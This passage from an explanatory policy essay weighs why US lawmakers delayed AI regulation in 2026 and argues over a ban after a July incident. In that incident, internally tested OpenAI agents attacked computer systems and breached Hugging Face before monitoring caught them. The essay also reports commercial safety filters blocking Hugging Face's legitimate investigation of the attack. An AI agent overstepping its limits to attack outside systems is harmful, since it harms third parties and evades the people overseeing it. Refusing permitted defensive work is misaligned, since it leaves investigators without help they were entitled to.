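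Trump found the pleas suspicious and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A person can consistently trust companies to build safe products and distrust their reasons for wanting a law, because established firms can benefit from rules that burden newcomers. But that trust then rests on the companies' commercial interest in avoiding accidents, which didn't prevent the one in July.

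#### Lobbying and ordinary delay

Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, has a simpler explanation. He says technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund politicians' campaigns, and he doubts that Congress "will ever bite the hand that feeds it". The AI industry does spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

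OpenAI emailed congressional offices asking them to pass a law with national requirements, so companies are not simply blocking every law. Lobbying better explains what kind of law gets written. Both the Senate draft and the Obernolte–Trahan bill would replace state laws with a single federal standard, which many companies prefer, while no leading company asked Congress to pass the Sanders–Casar ban. None of this shows that money changed any votes, because none of these bills reached a vote.

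Some of the delay had ordinary causes. The House was about to leave for six weeks to campaign, and Johnson had ruled out action before then. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, cited the short timetable and other priorities. Congress struggles to pass big laws on any subject, and Solender notes that the parties cooperate most often after crises. The new Congress will have more time, so its first months will show how much of the delay was due to the short timetable.

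#### Which explanation fits

At one news conference, Johnson said that the danger was overstated, that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would help China. Better evidence of danger would weaken the first argument, but he could keep his position by relying on the other two.

The best explanation for Trump's position is that he doesn't believe AI will cause human extinction, wants to win the AI race, and thinks existing powers can deal with lesser dangers. For the British government, the best explanation is that it accepts the danger but prefers global rules. The leading Senate negotiators agreed that some catastrophic risks needed a law but disagreed about what it should say. Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation in all three cases.

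Nobody in these exchanges said that the government must wait until scientists find the danger threshold, but the missing threshold still matters. If scientists could show that a particular model was close to the point of disaster, it would be much harder to call the danger a hoax or leave it to the companies. While the threshold is unknown, politicians can decide on other grounds, as many did in 2026.

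Public opinion pushed the other way, but not very precisely. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent distrusted the leaders of AI companies. A guardrail can be anything from a warning label to a ban, so a politician could satisfy most of those people without restricting frontier AI.

### The case against using the accident to justify a ban

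Someone can accept every fact about the July incident and still oppose strict limits. OpenAI was running the models without the protections it gives its public products. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On this view, the accident was a failure of ordinary security, and the remedy is to use the protections that already exist. OpenAI has strong reasons to do so without a new law, because it lost time and the accident damaged its reputation.

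Hugging Face's experience is an even better argument for caution about restrictions. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. But a law that kept capable models from the public could also keep them from the people who defend computer networks, while criminals and hostile states ignored it.

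Opponents can add that hacking is already a crime, that courts can already award damages, and that a long pause would delay the medical breakthroughs that Casar himself hopes for. They can also cite the thalidomide law as a precedent. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that it had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half without clearly making them more effective. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused. Still, patients who go without a drug that nobody developed are as hard to identify as the people a precaution saves, and a law passed in alarm can last for decades.

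The argument about ordinary security has a gap, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight before checking whether it would have caught the attack. The result therefore probably overstates how well the monitoring works. The company also had useful protections in July that it did not switch on for these internal tests. Its staff missed or misread the signs for weeks, and outsiders announced the break-in first. A rule that made companies monitor their internal tests, and stop when they could not explain an alarm, would address those failures directly and cost far less than a pause. This accident alone is not enough to justify banning superintelligence, because the case for a ban depends on whether the same protections would work against a much more capable system.
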